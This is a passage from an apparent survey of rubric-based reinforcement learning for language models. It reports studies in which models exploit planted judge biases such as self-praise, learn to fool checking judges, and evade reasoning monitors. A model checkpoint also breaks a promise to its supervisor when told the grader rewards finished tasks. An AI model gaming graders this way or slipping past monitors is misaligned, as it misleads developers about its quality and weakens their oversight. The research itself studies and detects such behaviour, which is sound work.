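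The remedy in *Chasing the Tail* is to keep adding criteria that separate the current best answers. GPT-4.1 examines the two highest-scoring answers in a pool, identifies a difference and turns it into a criterion. In one medical example, two answers tied until the rubric required a statement that the patient needed urgent imaging. Here are the results for medical questions, where the win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one in training:

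| Reward | Agreement on pairs from the stronger model | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| After comparing four pairs of strong answers | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| After comparing four pairs from a more varied pool | 47.9% | 34.4% |

The agreement figures come from a sample of training prompts that included non-medical ones. The varied pool produced the best model after training despite slightly lower agreement, so accuracy on the best answers isn't the only thing that matters. Imitating a strong model's answers, without reinforcement learning, gave a win rate of 25.8%, higher than training on the initial rubric did. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubric peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

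### Planted biases

A researcher who sees scores rise often can't tell whether the model has improved or found a flaw in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the difference visible in CHERRL, a test environment described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored replies against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 to any reply with a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, self-praise and phrases of blessing. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on tasks from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a collection of detailed instructions.

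The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The six runs differed greatly in how soon the hacking began. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature was more common in successful replies than in unsuccessful ones:

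| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were rarer in successful replies generally took longer to spread. A developer who stopped the HealthBench run at step 400 would have seen no sign of a bias that later ruined the model. The exact timings may not apply elsewhere, because real biases are probably weaker and less clear-cut than a fixed bonus.

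Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late replies in the training log without access to the judges' separate scores. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time failed to flag three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

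Outside CHERRL, researchers usually have to compare the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of hacking, since a constant difference in strictness wouldn't make the gap grow. It tries to limit hacking by scoring each reply on a random subset of the criteria, which makes it harder for a model to rely on one badly judged item. But the stronger judge can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write replies that also fooled the judge meant to check them.

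### Rubrics that change during training

A developer can also revise the rubric as new tricks appear. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions online and write reports with citations. At each training step, another model reads several reports on the same question and writes new criteria. Some reward useful findings that the rubric didn't cover, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which can make citations look more precise.

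The system removes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and, of the rest, keeps those whose scores vary most. The initial criteria, which a model writes after searching the web, stay throughout. This pruning keeps the rubric short and focused on differences that the model being trained can still learn from. However, the system might drop a rule against copying once the model stopped copying, and the habit could return until the system wrote the rule again.

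Training raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of that gain doesn't depend on changing the rubric, because removing the new criteria lowered scores by at most 2 points. The quality of the initial criteria also mattered. In a shorter experiment, criteria based on a web search raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, while one general set of instructions for every question raised it only to 54.8. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better benchmark results.

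### Learning what the grader wants

A model may learn something more general than a list of tricks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded, then observed how the copies' behaviour changed.

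In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and completing a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The model's tendency to choose what the grader rewards also grew across a set of 14 coding evaluations.

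The study didn't test rubrics specifically, and it followed only one model's training run. But it suggests a problem that better criteria may not solve. A model that follows its developer's intentions and one that follows its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so high scores on a good rubric can't show which kind the developer has.

### Training for emotional support

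For conversations with a hidden state, researchers have mostly trained models on the estimated feelings of simulated users. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a model by the simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation. It calls these rewards verifiable, but the score comes from a simulation, not a person. *EIBench* (2026) instead rewards each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) score both the model's reasoning about the person and its final reply. They warn that reinforcement learning can make supportive replies repetitive, and they give redundant ones less weight.

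*MICA* uses EMPA's own ratings as the training signal. The reward for a turn is the reduction in the person's distance from the ideal balance:

reward = |P(t−1)| − |P(t)|.

For Lin Xiaoyue, the affirmation gets a reward of 29.5 − 26.5 = 3.0, and the study advice gets 29.5 − 32.0 = −2.5. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the total reduction in distance, so extra turns don't raise the total unless they reduce the distance further. *MICA* also gives each reply some credit for later progress, because a good question may not help until several turns later.

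Training on one score for the whole conversation raised Qwen3-32B's EMPA score from 68.9 to 73.6. A simpler method with a reward for each turn reached 78.3, and MICA reached 84.2. This is good evidence that scoring each turn is more useful for training than giving a single final score, at least for raising EMPA scores. The training judge was a different model from EMPA's usual judge, so the gain can't come entirely from learning one judge's habits.

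The test still used the same rubric and formula as the training. Because EMPA updates the simulated user's state before the user replies, a model could also earn credit for words that don't help. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.7 points on each of EQ-Bench and EmoBench. These tests and EMPA's simulated users can't show whether someone like Lin would feel better understood by the trained model than by the original.
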